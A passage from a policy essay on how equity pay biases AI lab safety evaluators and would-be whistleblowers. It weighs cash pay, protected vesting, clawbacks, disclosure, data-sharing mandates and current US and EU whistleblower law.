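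But changing evaluators' future pay doesn't affect the shares they already own. Someone with $10 million of old stock has much the same stake in the next release however her next bonus is paid. To avoid this conflict, the lab would have to buy her shares, let her sell before her colleagues can, or hire evaluators who never had shares. The benefit is also uncertain, because agents on fixed fees in the experiment by Moore and colleagues were still biased towards their clients.

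The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has set out the strongest objection he knows of, without necessarily endorsing it. The objection is that an evaluator who loses money by stopping a release sends a more credible signal than one who loses nothing. Her colleagues may also see her as one of them, and so be more willing to respect a decision that costs them all money.

In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, a lab tests 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous, and evaluators with equity raise the alarm only when they are very sure.

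| | Evaluators paid in cash | Evaluators with equity |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Safe models flagged | 18 of 90 | 3 of 90 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 33% | 67% |
| Chance that an unflagged model is dangerous | 1.4% | 4.4% |

A warning from evaluators with equity is twice as likely to be right as one from evaluators paid in cash. But evaluators with equity miss four dangerous models instead of one, which makes their reassurances less credible, and most of what evaluators write is reassurance. Suppose managers always act on warnings from evaluators with equity. Evaluators paid in cash would then help catch more dangerous models only if managers acted on more than two thirds of their correct warnings. Greenblatt worries that managers might not, and they could easily justify ignoring warnings from cash-paid evaluators, who raise two false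 alarms for every real one.

One reply is that a company should act on the estimate of risk, preferably by rules it fixed in advance, regardless of what the estimate costs the evaluator. Greenblatt agreed but didn't expect labs to have a system that worked so well, and he still concluded that they should ideally pay evaluators in cash. He would be comfortable with equity only if he were confident that the evaluators were incorruptible altruists.

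Evaluators paid in cash might also end up with lower status than their colleagues. An evaluator who had taken cash instead of Anthropic shares in the spring of 2025 would probably have missed a more than tenfold gain. Ambitious researchers might avoid the job, and moving people between evaluation and other teams would be awkward. But the people most willing to take cash would be those who doubted that the shares would rise sharply, and a lab would benefit from having a few of them.

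Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025, discussed this problem when explaining his own decision to accept equity. He distinguishes four policies:

- The lab pays nobody in equity.
- It pays safety staff in cash, but as much as it pays everyone else.
- It pays safety staff substantially less than other staff.
- It leaves pay as it is, but people expect safety staff to give up their equity voluntarily.

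The third policy would drive away strong researchers who are somewhat interested in safety and also want to be well paid, a group Carlsmith thinks may be growing. The fourth would have a similar effect, and would cost the most conscientious people the most. Only the first deals with managers, who have the largest holdings and the most influence over releases. Carlsmith decided to accept the conflict for now, citing donations, his freedom and his family among other reasons, and said he might give up the equity later. He also noted that a cash salary can bias people, since they may avoid making trouble for fear of losing it.

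### Equity that a warning can't cost

Paying evaluators in cash would not help an engineer on another team who discovers a danger. In the worked example of a public warning, forfeiting unvested shares made up $2 million of her $2.65 million expected cost. Changing the terms of her equity could remove most of that cost without replacing the equity.

The easiest change is for a lab to give up any power to cancel vested equity or to exclude its holder from tender offers. OpenAI's exit agreements showed that exclusion can be nearly as effective a threat as cancellation. A lab loses almost nothing by giving up both powers unless it planned to use them. If an employee steals trade secrets, the lab can sue instead.

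A more generous term would let an employee who reports a danger in good faith keep vesting even if the company dismisses her. In the example, this would cut the expected cost of a warning to $650,000. The evidence for this term is indirect. Employees time their resignations around vesting dates, so they care about forfeiture, but nobody has tested whether protecting unvested shares leads to more warnings.

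The main objection is that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a report first to get the extra vesting, and with $4 million at stake some people would. A lab could limit this abuse by letting an outside arbitrator decide whether a report was honest, or by capping the extra vesting at a year. Paying out the value in cash would also free employees from worrying about the share price after they report.

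Gitau and colleagues describe American case law on unvested equity as thin and contested. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a court held that stock options were not wages. Gitau and colleagues warn that a remedy might cover only 20% to 30% of an employee's real loss. The share would be even smaller for the employee in the example, because her lost income is $900,000 and her unvested shares are worth $4 million. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) propose adding one sentence to federal law that would explicitly define taking back equity as unlawful retaliation.

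### Deferred pay and clawbacks

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bankers collected bonuses on profits that later turned into losses. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at each of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers together took out roughly $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales from 2000 to 2008. International standards in 2009 called for large banks to defer around 40% to 60% of senior staff's variable pay for at least three years. From 2015, British rules also required banks to be able to demand bonuses back for seven years, a power known as clawback.

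A lab could similarly hold back part of its executives' and evaluators' pay until it has had time to learn whether a model is as safe as they said. This would suit dangers that take years to appear.

The evidence from banks is discouraging, though. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had incentives closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the financial crisis, and perhaps did worse. The chief executives had not sold their shares beforehand, and they lost enormous sums. Having money at risk for years doesn't make people careful about a danger they don't see, and motivated belief can keep them from seeing it.

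Clawbacks can change behaviour when the offence is easy to define. Lilian Chan and colleagues found that companies had to correct their accounts less often after adopting them. But their later work found that these companies shifted towards making business decisions that flattered their results, which don't trigger a clawback. If a lab reclaimed pay whenever a safety test turned out to be wrong, its staff would have a reason not to run the test.

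Listed American companies must reclaim some executive pay after correcting their accounts. That rule now applies to Anthropic, but safety failures don't trigger it, and it doesn't cover shares that vest with time alone.

Deferral also makes it more expensive to speak out. If an employee receives $1 million of shares every year and each grant vests in equal annual parts over four years, she has $1.5 million unvested just before each new grant. With seven-year vesting, she would have $3 million. If a warning carried a 50% chance of dismissal, her expected loss would rise from $750,000 to $1.5 million. A clawback goes further by letting the company take back vested pay, the same threat that made OpenAI's exit papers so effective. A lab that adopted either would need to exempt people who report dangers honestly and let someone outside management decide who loses pay.

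### Decision-makers without shares

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of its board, applies the idea of disinterested judgement at the top of the company. OpenAI's nonprofit parent was supposed to control its business in a similar way.

Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that such arrangements protect the public well. Investors, founders and partners who supply computing power all have informal influence because the company needs what they provide. Trustees with perfect motives might still give way if the alternative was to watch the company fail. They may be less conflicted than insiders, but they also know less, so they may be worse at recognising a danger.

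The staff revolt at OpenAI in November 2023 showed how informal influence can defeat a board's formal power. Trustees are also several steps removed from the test results, because they elect directors, who supervise managers, who read reports by evaluators with shares. The trust would probably be more useful if some evaluators were paid in cash rather than shares and reported to it directly.

Capping profits is another way to weaken the incentive, and OpenAI once capped the returns of both investors and employees. Weiss argues that owners with a capped upside become warier of financial risk, and so less willing to give up money now for a safer product that might pay off later. This seems to depend on how close an owner is to the cap. One who has reached it gains nothing from faster growth but could still lose everything in an accident, and should therefore favour caution, while one far below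 it has much the same incentives as any shareholder. The clearer drawback is that caps may drive away capital and talent, and OpenAI's rivals didn't have them.

Outside auditors are a less drastic option. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, with screening for conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor who owns no shares in a lab may still have a conflict of interest, because they may want the lab to hire them again the next year.

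### Declaring financial interests

Medical research relies heavily on disclosure. Under a US rule from 1995, tightened in 2011, scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or related agencies must tell their university about financial interests connected with their work. They must report payments from a listed company and stock in it if these total more than $5,000, and any stock in a private company. The university decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the research. If so, it must manage the conflict, for example by bringing in an independent monitor, changing who does the work or requiring the scientist to sell the stock. It must also make the conflict public or reveal it on request.

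Disclosure alone can make biased advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if their conflict was secret and $24 if they had to disclose it. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate after giving fair warning, or inflated their figures because they expected the discount.

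Experts don't necessarily make better use of disclosures. In a trial at an emergency medicine journal, Leslie John and colleagues showed the authors' declared interests to randomly chosen reviewers. The disclosures made no detectable difference to the reviewers' ratings of the papers.

Disclosure seems to work better when people can avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they had to disclose it. So requiring evaluators to declare their shares might help at a lab that also offered them cash instead. Where everyone has equity, readers of a system card already know that the people who wrote it do, so a general statement that they hold shares would add nothing. Disclosing the size of each evaluator's stake, even in broad bands, would be more informative.

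The university rule makes each institution responsible for managing its scientists' conflicts of interest. An AI lab would be a poor choice for that job because it has the same financial interest as its staff.

### Requiring everyone to share

It may be easier to protect openness by requiring it directly than by changing pay. In 2003 the NIH began requiring funding applications for more than $500,000 a year to include a data-sharing plan. It later required scientists who scanned whole genomes for links to disease to deposit their results in a shared database.

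*Codifying Collegiality* (Pham-Kanter, Zinner and Campbell, 2014) reports a 2013 survey in which 1,165 American life scientists rated what had influenced their sharing. Of these scientists, 65% (and 75% of the geneticists) said NIH policies had increased their sharing. Only 35% said the same of journals' rules.

These are opinions about influence, not measurements of it. Refusals of requests had not clearly fallen since 2000, so the policies may have changed what scientists deposited more than how they responded to one another's requests. Still, about 90% of those required to put data in a repository said they always did so. They faced little threat of punishment. Only 4% of respondents had ever complained to a funder, journal or professional association about someone who failed to share, and 30% of grant reviewers gave the sharing plans no weight.

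Pham-Kanter and colleagues suggest that the policies worked partly because they applied to everyone the NIH funded. A scientist who shares while her rivals don't may fall behind, but a common rule removes that disadvantage. Repositories also spared scientists from answering requests one by one. Universities require formal agreements before researchers send materials elsewhere, but 24% of respondents sometimes or always broke that rule, mostly because the agreements took too long.

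AI labs don't depend on NIH grants, so only a government could impose a common rule on them. The rule could reasonably require risk tests and incident reports, which give competitors little help, and exempt training methods. It would work the same way whether or not staff held shares. The obvious weakness is that a lab could easily comply by publishing a long safety document that told readers very little. Similarly, Pham-Kanter and colleagues suspected that some of the deposited data was too poor to use.

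### Whom whistleblower law protects

American law protects AI staff unevenly, and the most relevant bill was still in Congress this autumn. The main protections look like this in December 2026:

| Law | Status | Who is covered | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, general labour law | In force | Employees | Violations of any law |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Staff who assess or manage critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 |
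| New York, general labour law | In force | Current and former employees, some contractors | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | Employees the act defines as covered | Breaches of the act and serious threats to public safety |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill | Current and former employees, contractors | Federal violations, and substantial and specific dangers |
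| EU Whistleblower Directive | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, former staff, shareholders and others | Breaches of the AI Act |

California law matters most because the leading American labs have their headquarters there. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies the state's general labour law as the most important existing protection for lab employees. The law covers reports made to the government or inside the company, but not reports of a serious danger that breaks no law.

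SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, partly fills that gap, but it protects only reports of catastrophic danger, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection. A risk evaluator is covered, but an engineer on another team who notices the same problem may not be.

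New York's new AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. But the state's general labour law already protects workers who report dangers, even when no rule has been broken. In September 2026 the attorney general asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through an online portal, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

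The Illinois law, which takes effect on the same day, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, give monthly updates to anyone who reports one, and send directors a quarterly summary. Davis Wright Tremaine describes these duties as going beyond California's law, but that law, SB 53, contains very similar ones. Developers must also tell staff about their rights, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*.

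These state laws also help whistleblowers indirectly. In Illinois, for example, large developers will have to publish a safety framework from 2028, report serious incidents within 72 hours and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A researcher whose lab misreports a failed test could then report a violation of the law, which ordinary whistleblower protection covers. The fines, at up to $1 million for a first violation, are trivial for a company worth over $1 trillion.

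Since Anthropic went public, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act has covered its staff when they report shareholder fraud. Securities rules also forbid any company from using a contract to stop people from talking to the regulator, even if nobody stays silent because of it. Sayidali and colleagues report that the regulator brought a record number of such cases in 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. Neither rule does much to protect someone whose only concern is that a model is dangerous.

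Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who tell a manager, a regulator or Congress about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of that bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would suspend state AI laws for three years, which might remove some state protections.

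Gitau and colleagues support Grassley's bill but identify several gaps in it. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law might have to show that the company failed to "appropriately respond", so the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The bill would not protect outside evaluators who test models but aren't the lab's contractors. Nor would it stop a company from withdrawing support for an employee's visa, a threat that would be just as frightening if she were paid entirely in cash. It also doesn't specify whether it protects people who go to the press.

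EU law protects people who go public in limited circumstances, such as when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office also runs a reporting channel for AI, which Gitau and colleagues describe as the first of its kind. But the person must report a breach, and protection against dismissal depends on member states' laws. A researcher in San Francisco could use the channel, but those laws probably wouldn't protect her from dismissal.

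Even good protection is hard to use, because an employee has to show why the company dismissed her. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection, and she disputes the reason it gave. California already presumes that a dismissal within 90 days of certain protected complaints is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. Gitau and colleagues want the same presumption in federal law.

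### Protection and reward

Protection can at best return what a whistleblower has lost. If the employee in the worked example had a 60% chance of recovering her forfeited shares and lost income in court, the expected cost of her warning would fall from $2.65 million to about $1.2 million. If the court awarded her twice the value of the shares, as Gitau and colleagues propose, the expected award would almost cancel the cost, but she would still face years of litigation.

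A reward can make reporting profitable. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and people who expose fraud against the government can also claim a share of the money recovered. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* attributes about 70% of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023 to whistleblowers' tips. The law firm represents whistleblowers, and many of the cases might have come to light anyway.

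Dyck and colleagues found that employees expose far more fraud in healthcare, where rewards are common, which also suggests that rewards encourage reporting. Dey and colleagues provide better evidence because they used court rulings that made rewards more or less attractive in different parts of the country. Stronger incentives led employees to file more cases, with no sign that the extra cases were weaker.

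For rewards to work, the penalties would have to be large. Thirty per cent of a $1 million state fine is $300,000, which wouldn't cover the employee's remaining $1.2 million. If a company with $50 billion in revenue were fined 1% of it, a tenth of the fine would be $50 million. That might overcome almost anyone's reluctance, but it would also give people a reason to exaggerate a danger, or to let it grow until the fine was bigger. Some who would have warned out of duty might dislike being seen to do it for money.

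One reader of the cash-pay proposal suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then giving them a huge prize. Only people with other income could take such a job, and if a warning led the lab to avert a disaster, the evaluator who gave it might never be proved right.

Ordinary whistleblower rewards depend on a regulator proving a violation and collecting a penalty, so a researcher who thinks a lawful release carries a 2% chance of catastrophe would have nothing to claim. Protection from retaliation can cover her if the law requires only that her belief was reasonable.
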